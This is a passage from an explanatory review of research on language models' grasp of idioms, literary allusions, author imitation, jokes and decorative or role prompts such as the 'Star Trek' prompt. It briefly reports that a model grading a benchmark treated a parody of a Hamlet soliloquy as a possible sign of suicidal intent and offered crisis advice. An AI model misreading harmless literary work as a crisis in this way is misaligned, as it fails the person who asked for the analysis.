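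GPT-4o scored about 91% in English and Chinese, but only about 72% in Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Comparing models gives better evidence about exposure than comparing languages, because every model was tested on the same idioms. Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher than GPT-4o in Chinese (93.4% to 91.4%) but much lower in Turkish (40.3% to 71.8%). Harder Turkish idioms can't explain why each model led in a different language. The obvious explanation is a difference in training text, although that difference could have improved Qwen's Chinese in general as well as its knowledge of idioms.

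To test recall, the researchers removed the last word of an idiom and asked the model to supply it. A model that completes "every cloud has a silver" with "lining" has probably memorised the phrase. They left out idioms whose last word was easy to guess without having memorised them. GPT-4o completed 67.2% of the remaining English idioms and 26.1% of the Korean ones.

Every model was better at understanding idioms it could complete than idioms it couldn't, by 3.8 to 15.8 percentage points depending on the model and language. Yet GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 72.4% of the Turkish idioms it couldn't complete. A model can therefore identify an idiom's meaning without recalling its exact words, though the definition may have been in its training data.

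An idiom's wording can also help models understand it. The researchers asked the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each idiom's meaning follows from its words. The English idioms that GPT-4o got right averaged 2.69, and those it got wrong averaged 2.09. This suggests that the models partly work out meanings from the words. But the models rated the idioms after seeing their meanings, and a familiar idiom may simply seem easier to work out.

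Adding an example sentence helped most where the models had known least:

| Language | GPT-4o, no sentence | GPT-4o, with sentence | Qwen2.5-32B, no sentence | Qwen2.5-32B, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5% | 95.2% | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| German | 88.3% | 94.6% | 73.8% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 90.6% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| Korean | 75.9% | 92.4% | 51.5% | 82.1% |
| Turkish | 71.2% | 90.7% | 37.3% | 69.2% |

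Adding a sentence of context cut GPT-4o's gap between English and Turkish from about 20 points to under 5, so context can evidently replace much stored knowledge. But many of these sentences were dictionary examples, chosen to illustrate a meaning, and the model picked its answer from a list. A short instruction may therefore help much less.

### Steering a model towards memory or reasoning

Almheiri and colleagues also tried to shift models towards recall or inference directly. *Steering* changes the numbers inside a model while it is running, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. The researchers recorded h for prompts that call for reasoning and for prompts that call for memory, then subtracted one average from the other:

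r = average h for reasoning prompts − average h for memory prompts

They then replaced h with h + 0.1r to push the model towards reasoning, or with h − 0.1r to push it towards memory.

Pushing two small models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B, towards either of the two abilities raised their average accuracy by about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, and pushing towards memory often helped slightly more. If the models had lacked one of the abilities, pushing them towards the other should have lowered their accuracy. Directions calculated from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, worked about as well as those calculated from idiom questions.

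The researchers conclude that recall and reasoning are hard to separate, because stored meanings give a model candidates to reason about. That is plausible, but these results support it only weakly. In a language with 100 idioms, one more correct answer raises the recall score by a percentage point. The researchers also chose the best layer separately for each language and task, which may account for some of the gains. Before any steering, Qwen-3 4B scored 61.9% on sentences in the high-tier languages, about twice its 30.6% in the main comparison, so the small models' scores seem to depend heavily on how the test is run.

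### Choosing an idiom and explaining one

Recognising an idiom's meaning in a list is easier than using the idiom. Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Understanding*, tested 22 models on Kinayat, a dataset of Egyptian Arabic idioms. For 150 of the idioms, the models did three two-option tasks: choosing the idiom's meaning, choosing its meaning with the help of an example sentence, and choosing which idiom belonged in a sentence.

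The models averaged 78.5% on meaning alone and 89.2% with the sentence, but only 64.5% when choosing the idiom, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at choosing the idiom, with 85.3%, compared with 95.3% for understanding idioms.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers created the incorrect options. GPT-4.1 wrote the false meanings without seeing the idioms, while a native speaker picked real idioms that could plausibly fit the sentences. The real idioms may be harder to rule out. Also, most instructions require a model only to understand an idiom, not to choose one.

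In the same study, models completed an average of 75.4% of English proverbs but only 10.7% of Arabic ones. The gap was much smaller on a two-option test of understanding, where they averaged 90.9% in English and 86.6% in Arabic. One Egyptian proverb warns against selling water in the village of the water-sellers, meaning that one shouldn't try to outsmart experts. A reader who has never heard it can get close to the meaning without knowing that Egypt's water-sellers once lived together. With only two options, a rough idea was also often enough to choose correctly.

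Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VIVID*, removed the options altogether. They asked eight models to explain 1,636 Vietnamese idioms and proverbs, and GPT-4.1 graded the explanations from 0 to 5. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did best with an average of 2.46, which is the basis for the paper's statement that even the top models achieve less than 50% correctness. With three examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 2.6, slightly more than half marks, while GPT-4o fell to 2.04 because it copied the examples' moralising tone. The researchers describe four kinds of error:

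- *Literal over-interpretation*, which despite its name means finding a metaphor in a plain statement. Models took a description of a buffalo's hide as a comment on human character.
- *Lexical gaps*, or misunderstanding old and rare words. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o took a word for a buffalo's markings to mean "sweet potato".
- *Cultural disconnection*, or losing the background of a folk saying, such as one based on farming experience.
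- *Pragmatic flattening*, or missing sarcasm and irony. Models often read a phrase that mocks superficial people as advice to be humble.

These scores look very different from MIDI's, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.5% of the Vietnamese questions right. The models and idioms differed, and almost half of the VIVID items contain uncommon vocabulary. Even so, near-perfect multiple-choice scores don't guarantee good explanations. The 50% figure also isn't very firm. When the researchers checked their grading method on 200 random items, human graders and GPT-4.1 both gave GPT-4o's explanations an average of about 3.5, a full point higher than in the main test.

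VIVID also gives little evidence that extra training in a language is enough. GreenMind, a 14-billion-parameter model specialised in Vietnamese, scored 1.09, the same as the multilingual Qwen-3 of that size.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest model in MIDI is GPT-5.2, and VIVID's commercial models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparisons between older and newer models gave mixed results. In Kinayat, Claude Sonnet 4 was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at choosing idioms, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 78.0% to 65.3%. Kim and colleagues found that QwQ, a version of Qwen2.5 trained to reason before answering, did better in all six languages. Current models probably recall and infer more than those tested, but nobody has shown that they no longer read literal phrases figuratively.

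### Idioms inside instructions

All of these tests measure comprehension or word choice. No experiment found so far uses an idiom to tell a model what to do and then scores the model's work. This matters because a model can know something and fail to act on it, as when it knows users' preferred units but doesn't use them.

Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models*, tested models on short conversations in which a proverb can imply what someone will do. In one, a person who wants to borrow a pen is asked for a notebook in return and replies, "Fair exchange is no robbery." The model has to infer that this person will lend the notebook. Strong models scored close to the maximum in many languages, which the researchers attributed to the training data containing idioms and their meanings. But the models only had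 to choose which of two actions would follow, and didn't have to carry one out.

Kim and colleagues asked a model to write sentences using Korean and Turkish idioms it had consistently misunderstood. The sentences scored higher when the prompt included the idiom's meaning. They also had GPT-4o grade how well sentences conveyed an idiom's meaning. Its grades correlated with human grades at only 0.11 when it relied on its own knowledge, but at 0.78 when the prompt supplied the meaning. For translations, the correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.67. Because only the added meaning changed, these results are good evidence that not knowing an idiom can make a model do a task worse. However, the idioms were part of the material the model worked on, and the instructions themselves were in plain language.

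A direct test could give a model "Put the Leeds contract on ice and let the client know" and "Postpone the Leeds contract and let the client know", then compare what it does with the contract. The test would need several literal versions, because wording affects performance even without idioms. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) examined instructions that require an exact count. A version using "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a positive version that asked for the same thing. Moving the target later in the positive instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points, and making the instruction longer lowered it by 6.7. If a model did worse with "put on ice" than with "postpone", the cause could be the instruction's length or word order. Supplying the idiom's meaning in some prompts would help show whether missing knowledge was responsible.

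## Instructions that name a book, an author or a comedy sketch

An idiom usually has one accepted meaning that fits in a dictionary entry. The name of a play or a novelist stands for far more, and someone who uses it in an instruction usually means only part of that. To follow "write it like the Dead Parrot sketch", a model has to know the sketch and work out which of its features the writer wants.

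### Which books a model has memorised

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested which novels GPT-4 had memorised. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names. They hid that name and asked the model to supply it. In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for example, the narrator curses someone for not telling her about the man she is about to interview. The missing name is Kate, but nothing in the passage reveals it. One of the researchers tried the test and got nothing right, and answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model had seen the text before.

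GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter book and 70% on *Emma*, but far lower on most books. Its average was 24.4% on novels from before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% on bestsellers and 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. *OWL* (2025) later found a similar contrast between famous titles and less prominent ones.

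Scores rose with the number of web pages that quoted a book. For books still in copyright, many of those pages were reviews, study guides and collections of quotations, so GPT-4 may have memorised parts of some novels without training on the whole text. The test can't show whether GPT-4 learned a passage from the full book or from pages that quoted it, unlike experiments that leave fiction out of training.

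Chang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 did better at other tasks when it knew the book. In one task, it had to name the year a book was published from a 250-word passage. It was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it had memorised best, and by 14.5 years for the tenth it had memorised least. In a second task, it had to estimate how much time passes in the story during the passage. Its estimates correlated with human ones at 0.50 for the best-memorised tenth and 0.27 for the least-memorised. That difference could be due to chance, and it almost disappeared when the researchers compared fifths instead of tenths (0.47 and 0.46). Knowing the book clearly helped when the answer was a fact about the book, but helped much less, if at all, when the model had to interpret the passage.

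When GPT-4 got a name wrong, it was much more likely to give a character from a book it had memorised well than from one it had barely memorised. Newer models have probably memorised more, but alluding to an obscure novel is still riskier than alluding to *Alice*.

### Writing in the style of a named author

A model may know who appears in a novel but be unable to write like its author. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each model and writer had to produce up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

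In the first half of the experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the human writers. It contained the author's name, 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and details of the new excerpt's content. In the second half, the researchers *fine-tuned* a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's complete works except the passages that the imitations were to match. The prompt for these models gave only the author's name, the length and the content.

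The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's excerpt. The figures for prompting are approximate conversions of the odds ratios in the paper.

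| Readers | Judging | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |

These results don't show how much knowledge a model can draw on when given only an author's name. The prompted models had 20 excerpts and a description as well as the name, and still lost clearly when the trained writers judged them. They would presumably have done no better with the name alone, but the researchers didn't test this. The fine-tuned models had only the name, but each had been trained on a single author and might have written in that author's style whatever name the prompt contained.

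It's also unclear whether fine-tuning taught GPT-4o much new about the authors. Having more of an author's text to train on did not lead to better imitations. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by prompting but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The trained writers tended to reject excerpts that the detector rated as machine-like, partly because these contained more clichés. So fine-tuning may have worked largely by removing a chatbot's writing habits, which had kept the model from fully using what it already knew. The two halves of the experiment also differed in their authors and models, so the comparison isn't exact.

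In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) studied how well models imitate people who aren't famous. They gave six newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, sample reviews by 100 Amazon customers and asked for new reviews in the same style. An imitation counted as successful if a program that measures differences in style placed it as close to the sample as two reviews by the same person usually are. Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than real reviewers repeat themselves. Giving a model examples evidently doesn't guarantee that it will imitate the style rather than copy the words.

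### Recognising allusions and explaining jokes

An allusion often comes without a name, so the model first has to notice it. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that researchers still lack good benchmarks for this, but a small experiment on the novelist Cormac McCarthy, whose prose often echoes the Bible, is somewhat encouraging. For *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a language model wrote new passages in McCarthy's style with planted echoes of the King James Bible. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 12 out of 12 on these, and almost never reported an echo in passages that had none. Because the passages were new, the models couldn't have been repeating what critics had written about them.

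All three models missed one real allusion, the one scholars had discussed most. In *The Road*, the clocks stop at 1:17, which critics connect with Revelation 1:17. The link is a number rather than a shared phrase, and the models seem to have recognised allusions mainly by their wording, which works well for a text as widely quoted as the Bible.

Explaining what a text does with its material is harder. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) collected 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, each with a reference answer. Experts graded the replies of 17 models. Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3% of the available marks, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (64.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59.9%). The 17 models averaged 45.3% on logic and 35.1% on literary analysis. The graders could see which model had written each reply, and each reply received only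 one grade. Marking against one scholar's answer may also penalise a good alternative reading. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that scholars can disagree with an interpretation and still recognise that it is well supported.

Jokes make it easier to see the effect of missing a reference. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, asked eight models to explain 600 jokes. One was about a detergent brand that could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because it had found a market in teenage snacks. The joke alludes to a craze in 2018, when teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The explanations from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the larger Llama model all mentioned the craze, but those from their smaller versions didn't. GPT-4o Mini's explanation, which a user who didn't know about the craze might well believe, was that teenagers are messy eaters and so must be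 good for detergent sales.

But missing references account for only part of the difficulty. The odds of a good explanation were about 44% lower for jokes about particular people and events than for puns on words that sound alike, but they were also about 40% lower for other jokes from the same internet forum, which needed only common sense. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) found that models whose reasoning training covered only science and mathematics still explained cartoon captions well, so general reasoning evidently matters too. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones probably know the laundry craze.

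Language models may not know everything that people joke about. The 1,253 internet memes in *MemeBench* (2026) refer to 2,072 people, characters and other entities, and 86.9% of these appear in only one meme. A model that knew only the most famous works would not recognize most of these entities.

### One speech, two instructions

Suppose an employee wants to speak against a plan to move the office. The employee could name a scene from Shakespeare or describe the result:

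- "Write a speech against the office move, like Mark Antony's at Caesar's funeral."
- "Write a speech against the office move. Start by saying that I haven't come to criticise the directors. Keep calling them sensible people, and after each compliment mention a fact that makes it harder to believe. Never say outright that they are wrong; let the staff work it out for themselves."

In *Julius Caesar*, Brutus helps kill Caesar, then lets Antony speak at the funeral provided that Antony doesn't blame the killers. Antony keeps calling Brutus an honourable man while giving the crowd reasons to doubt it, until they riot.

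Six words about Antony in the first instruction replace 44 words of description in the second. They also convey that Antony repeats the same compliment until it sounds like an insult, which the description leaves out. A writer may remember that effect without being able to explain it, but a model that knows the speech could still reproduce it.

The shorter instruction is more ambiguous, however. Antony's speech has insincere praise, but it also has verse, a famous opening line, props (Caesar's torn cloak and his will), tears and an incitement to riot. The employee might or might not want each of these six features, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Knowing the play doesn't help much in choosing between them, because a writer who wanted any of several combinations could have used the same words. In the inference formula, P(words | task) is similar for all of these, so the choice depends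 on P(task), or what people usually want from a speech at work. That rules out inciting a riot and probably the verse, but not necessarily a joke based on the opening line.

The description leaves fewer of these choices to the model, and it works for a reader who has never heard of Antony. Combining the name and the description is often best: "Write a speech against the office move, like Mark Antony's at Caesar's funeral, with the insincere praise but in plain modern English." This instruction is 22 words long, less than half the length of the description. No experiment found so far compares pairs of instructions like these, so nobody knows how often a name leads models to the wrong features.

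### Copying the wrong features

Suppose an employee who opposes a company move asks for a speech modelled on Antony's funeral speech in *Julius Caesar*, which turns the crowd against Brutus while appearing to praise him. A model could know Antony's speech by heart and still write "Friends, colleagues, countrymen" followed by mock-Elizabethan praise of the directors that sounds completely sincere. The employee would recognise the source at once, but the speech would support the move.

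Tests of analogy examine a similar mistake. In a story from *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), a teacher wants a pay rise, but the principal takes one and says there is no money for the teachers. In the matching story, a sailor wants a holiday on land, but the captain takes one and makes everyone else stay on the ship. The characters and settings differ, but the relations between the characters are the same. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) describes earlier results in which models did as well as people when analogous stories also looked alike, but often did worse than guessing when they didn't. A model can score below chance if it picks wrong options because their characters or settings are similar. An office meeting looks nothing like a Roman funeral, so the employee's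 request requires the harder kind of analogy, although choosing a matching story is a different task from writing one.

Foster and colleagues found that models often gave a familiar interpretation without checking it against the words in the question. In one question, they quoted a speech by Othello and asked how it shows his jealous suspicions of his wife, Desdemona. The play is known for Othello's jealousy, but in this speech he doesn't suspect her yet and is expressing his love. Questions with misleading premises or altered wording were among the hardest in the test, with an average score of 25.4%.

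Another question presents a soliloquy from *Hamlet* rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot. A good answer had to explain how the new style changes the meaning and turns the speech into a parody. All 17 models scored zero. When the researchers reworded the question and had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the answers, 168 of 170 still scored zero. In one case, Sol itself treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. The leading models certainly have knowledge of *Hamlet*, so a lack of it is unlikely to explain the scores. The question may not have made clear what kind of answer was required, but an instruction to write like Hamlet could be just as unclear.

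Surface features are sometimes what the writer means, so ignoring them altogether wouldn't solve the problem. In the *Dixit* games that Kommers and colleagues studied, one player gave the clue "David and Goliath" for a picture of two figures of different sizes, and meant only the difference in size, not the victory of the weaker side. Similarly, someone asking for a parody of Antony might mainly want the famous opening line.

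Developers could also encourage the wrong kind of copying through how they score replies. *LikeBench* (2025), which tests how likeable models are, includes a computer science student who has to take philosophy and begs, "give this Dobby a sock!" Dobby is a servant in the Harry Potter books who goes free when he receives a sock. A reply that understands this and answers the complaint earns four points out of five. The sample five-point reply also compares the professor to Dobby's former master and adds a line in Dobby's voice. That may be charming in conversation, but a model with the same habit could fill the employee's speech with togas and daggers.

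## The Star Trek prompt and other role prompts

The most famous prompt with a decorative reference is written in the style of *Star Trek*, the television series about the crew of a starship. In 2024 it seemed to make a language model better at school mathematics, but the original experiment is poor evidence that decorative references reliably improve answers. Later experiments give a better idea of what such additions change. Most of them tested *role prompts*, which tell a model to answer as a certain person, profession or character.

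### Sixty ways to encourage a model

The *Star Trek* prompt came out of a study of encouraging prompts. Chatbot users had been sharing tips such as telling the model to take a deep breath, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) tested whether they worked.

They varied the *system message*, a text that comes before the user's question and usually tells the model how to behave. Their messages had up to three parts: an opener such as "You are an expert mathematician", a task description, and a closer such as "This will be fun!" There were five options for the opener, three for the description and four for the closer, including leaving the part out, which gave 60 combinations.

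The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems told as short stories. Battle and Gollapudi used the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 problems of its test set, and counted an answer as correct only if the number was exactly right. They ran each combination on three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B, whose names include their size in billions of parameters. Every prompt contained four solved problems to show the format. In half of the runs, they asked the model to reason step by step before answering, which is called *chain of thought*.

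Chain of thought made far more difference than encouragement. With no system message, Llama2-70B solved 18% of 100 questions without chain of thought and 63% with it. Its chain-of-thought scores with the 60 combinations ranged only from 62% to 70%. The effect of encouragement also depended on the model, and Battle and Gollapudi concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend". With chain of thought, Mistral-7B's score rose from 35% with no system message to an average of 40% across the combinations, while Llama2-13B's fell from 47% to 45%.

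### How an optimiser arrived at "Captain's Log"

Trying out phrases by hand is slow, so Battle and Gollapudi also had each model improve its own system message. In *automatic prompt optimisation*, a program gets a model to write many prompts, scores each one on questions with known answers, and keeps the best. They used DSPy, an open-source library that includes several such programs. They don't say which one, but some of the resulting prompts contain stray labels, such as "Proposed Instruction", that match an optimiser called COPRO. By default, according to the source code published by DSPy, COPRO works like this:

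1. It gives the model a basic instruction and asks for nine alternatives. Each alternative has a new instruction and an *answer prefix*, a few words at the end of the prompt for the model to continue from. Together with the original, this makes ten candidates.
2. It tries every candidate on the same set of tuning questions and records the score.
3. It shows the model up to ten of the best candidates so far, with their scores, and asks for ten new ones.
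4. It scores the new candidates and asks for ten more. After the third round, it has scored 30 candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

Nothing in this procedure favours prompts that make sense to a person. DSPy's guide shows that the request for new candidates includes the sentence "Don't be afraid to be creative", and COPRO uses a setting that makes the model's choice of words unusually random, so we should expect some strange prompts.

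Tuning on 50 questions gave Llama2-70B a system message that begins "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence" and includes a request for the source of an anomaly. The answer prefix opens with "Captain's Log, Stardate" and continues with a report that the crew has plotted the course successfully. Neither text mentions mathematics or names *Star Trek*. The task was clear only from the rest of the prompt, which described a school mathematics problem and included the solved examples.

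### What the prompt scored

The optimiser chose the *Star Trek* prompt by its score on the 50 tuning questions. Battle and Gollapudi then tested it on the 50 different questions they had used to evaluate the hand-written prompts. The table shows how many questions Llama2-70B solved with chain of thought.

| System message | Tuning questions | Evaluation questions |
|---|---|---|
| *Star Trek* prompt | 66% | 52% |
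| Best hand-written prompt | 44% | 68% |
| None | not reported | 60% |
| Average of the 60 combinations | not reported | 62% |
| Worst of the 60 combinations | not reported | 56% |

The best hand-written prompt was "Solve the following math problem. I really need your help!" Battle and Gollapudi picked it by its score on the questions in the right-hand column, which gave it an advantage there. The *Star Trek* prompt had the same kind of advantage in the left-hand column. When they averaged the two columns, the *Star Trek* prompt was slightly ahead, 59% to 56%.

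But the fairest test of a prompt is on questions that weren't used to choose it. On those questions, the *Star Trek* prompt did worse than no system message and worse than all 60 combinations. The gap between 52% and 60% is only four questions, which is too small to show that the prompt did harm, but the experiment contains no good evidence that it helped.

The other optimised prompts did little better on the evaluation questions. Across the three models and four sizes of question set, they beat an empty system message in three comparisons, tied in three and lost in six.

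The story spread in a much simpler form. In the headline of *AIs are more accurate at math if you ask them to respond* (2024), Business Insider extended the finding to AIs in general and to answering as a *Star Trek* character, although it warned readers in the article not to take this as advice. The finding came from one model and one run of the optimiser. When the same model optimised its prompt with 10, 25 or 100 tuning questions, it produced three different texts: a geometry exercise, an invitation to picture the problem, and a thriller in which the life of a president's adviser is at stake. Battle and Gollapudi also didn't try the *Star Trek* prompt on the other two models, so nobody knew whether it would work on them.

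### Meaning, strangeness or luck

If the 66% on the tuning questions was more than an accident, one possible reason is that the reference evokes careful problem-solving. In *Star Trek* a competent crew usually works out the answer, and a model continuing text in that style might do the same. According to Business Insider, Battle gave New Scientist a similar explanation: the training data might have linked *Star Trek* with correct answers more often. If so, other prompts in the same style should also help, including on new questions. The score of 52% is weak evidence against this, since it comes from a single prompt and 50 questions.

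Perhaps the prompt's content hardly matters, and many odd prompts would have done as well. The same study offers some support for this. For Mistral-7B, tuning on 100 questions produced a system message about adding two numbers and printing "even" or "odd". With that message, the model averaged 41% over the tuning and evaluation questions, compared with 33% for the best hand-written prompt. For Llama2-13B, tuning on ten questions produced a message that incorrectly solves 2x + 3 = 7, giving x = 4 instead of 2. The model still solved half of the problems in both sets with this message, matching the best hand-written prompt on the evaluation questions and beating it on the tuning questions.

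Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, tested meaningless prompts more directly. They had models classify short texts, for example as positive or negative reviews, and put either the word "Answer:" or a string of random tokens between the text and the label. They drew 160 such strings, kept the one that worked best on 64 training examples, and measured its accuracy on separate test examples. On average, the chosen strings beat "Answer:" by about 10% in relative terms and came within 1% of prompts written by an optimiser. Because the test examples were new, these gains weren't just luck. Even a string drawn at random had a better than 40% chance of beating the human-chosen "Answer:". But the models were from 2023 or earlier, and picking a label is much simpler than solving a mathematics problem in several steps.

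Luck could still explain much of the *Star Trek* result. If an optimiser tried 30 prompts that would each solve 52% of problems in the long run, their scores on 50 questions would have a standard deviation of about √(0.52 × 0.48 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The best of 30 independent scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. Here that is 52% + 2 × 7% = 66%, the same as the *Star Trek* prompt's score.

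This calculation exaggerates the role of luck, because different prompts tend to get the same questions right and wrong. The best hand-written prompt also scored only 44% on the tuning questions, so they were probably harder than the evaluation questions, and the *Star Trek* prompt may really have helped with some of them. There is no score for an empty system message on those questions, so we can't tell how much the prompt helped.

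A better experiment would separate the three explanations by running the same search several times with different kinds of prompt:

- prompts that allude to *Star Trek*;
- equally dramatic prompts about an invented crew that no reader could recognise;
- nonsense of the same length;
- plain instructions.

The researchers would then test the winning prompt from each search, unchanged, on all the remaining GSM8K questions. Using 1,300 questions instead of 50 would reduce chance variation in a score from about 7 points to 1.4. If the reference matters, the *Star Trek* winners should do best. If strangeness is enough, the invented crew and the nonsense should do as well as *Star Trek*, and all three should beat the plain instructions. If the winners were just lucky, the differences should mostly disappear.

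Prompt optimisers have since improved. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* describes one that gives the model written feedback as well as a score, so the model can use that feedback to revise the prompt. The best prompt from any search still needs testing on questions that weren't used in the search.

Small samples have also continued to produce striking results. Udandarao (2026), in *Let My Crush See Me*, told Llama-3.1-70B that its crush was secretly watching and asked for its best possible effort. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 54% to 68%, or seven more correct answers out of 50. On a science test, it rose from 5% to 10%, or one more correct answer out of 20. Guessing on a four-option test would normally score about 25%, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise many of the answers. If so, a prompt could raise the score just by changing how the model laid out its reply. On questions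 about cause and effect, the same prompt lowered the score from 74% to 60%.

### Roles and correct answers

Role prompts are a more practical version of the same idea, and researchers have tested them on far more questions. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave nine open models 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering subjects from law to physics. They tried 162 roles, including lawyer, mother and software engineer, in prompts such as "You are a lawyer", and compared the results with those from the question alone.

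None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without a role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject did better than roles that didn't (a lawyer did better than a doctor on law, for example), but only by about 0.4 percentage points on average.

Choosing the best of 162 roles for each question, after seeing which answers were right, raised accuracy a great deal, but that many attempts at a question will often include a lucky one. Zheng and colleagues trained programs to predict the best role in advance, and most did barely better than choosing at random.

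Some of these differences on single questions may still be real. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested politeness rather than roles, but they repeated each question 100 times. They gave GPT-4o and its smaller version 198 difficult science questions, beginning with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The change in wording shifted GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Differences that large over 100 attempts are very unlikely to be due to chance. Across all 198 questions, the differences cancelled out almost completely.

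A decorative phrase can greatly change one answer without making the model better at the subject. The *Star Trek* prompt could likewise have helped with some of the 50 tuning questions and hurt on questions outside that set.

More recently, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the role shifts the model towards following the prompt and away from recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

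The results differed for two of their six models, which had learned to reason from examples written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Almost any role raised these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science tasks, and a matching expert had no clear advantage over a random role. Hu and colleagues think the extra text itself prompted longer reasoning. For these two models, the added words seem to have mattered more than their meaning.

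The most carefully controlled test is in *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026), which used Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from 2026. *Scientific Agents* compared detailed profiles of scientific professions with four alternatives: "You are a helpful assistant", the profile's opening sentence alone, a general guide to scientific rigour, and a profile from an unrelated field. On 4,488 questions from nine tests, the matching profiles scored an average of 0.6 points lower than the one-line prompt, with a margin of error that included zero. They also cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much per answer. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools, the profiles lowered the success rate from 56.7% to 46.7% because the model more often ran out of time or reached its length limit.

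The connection to the model kept failing, and on one test the short prompt produced a correct answer at the first attempt only 54.0% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the matching profile. The unrelated profile and the general guide were about as reliable as the matching profile, so the length or layout of the prompt must have caused the difference. Without these two controls, it could have been mistaken for a benefit of expertise.

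Battle has also become more sceptical of the old tricks. Two years after the *Star Trek* study, Battle told the BBC journalist Thomas Germain in *Do you have to be polite to AI*, "It was 100% a crapshoot back then." Experts quoted in the article said that with better models, flattery, politeness and threats are a waste of time for anyone who wants more accurate answers.

### Roles and the way an answer reads

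Roles do have a consistent effect on style. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models tested, the answers varied more between roles than between paraphrases, so the models were responding to more than a change of wording.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how role prompts change a model's answers. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions, such as whether chest pain on the stairs is a reason to worry, or how raising interest rates brings down inflation. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded several qualities of each answer from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced it.

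| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert in the field | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Detailed role chosen for the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The roles made answers sound more expert but also made them harder to read, and accuracy barely changed. Answers with detailed roles were longer and had more caveats and technical terms, and a judging model may rate longer answers as deeper. Detailed roles had slightly higher overall scores than no role on requests for advice, mainly in medicine and psychology, but answers without a role did better on requests for an explanation.

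Hu and colleagues similarly found that expert roles improved the grades for writing and for extracting information from a text, but lowered them for coding. In one example, Qwen's email asking a supervisor for feedback included a subject line and a list of points to comment on only when the prompt gave it a writing role. The model surely knew about subject lines already, and the role made it more likely to write one. On one test, a role telling the model to watch for safety problems raised the share of harmful requests it refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

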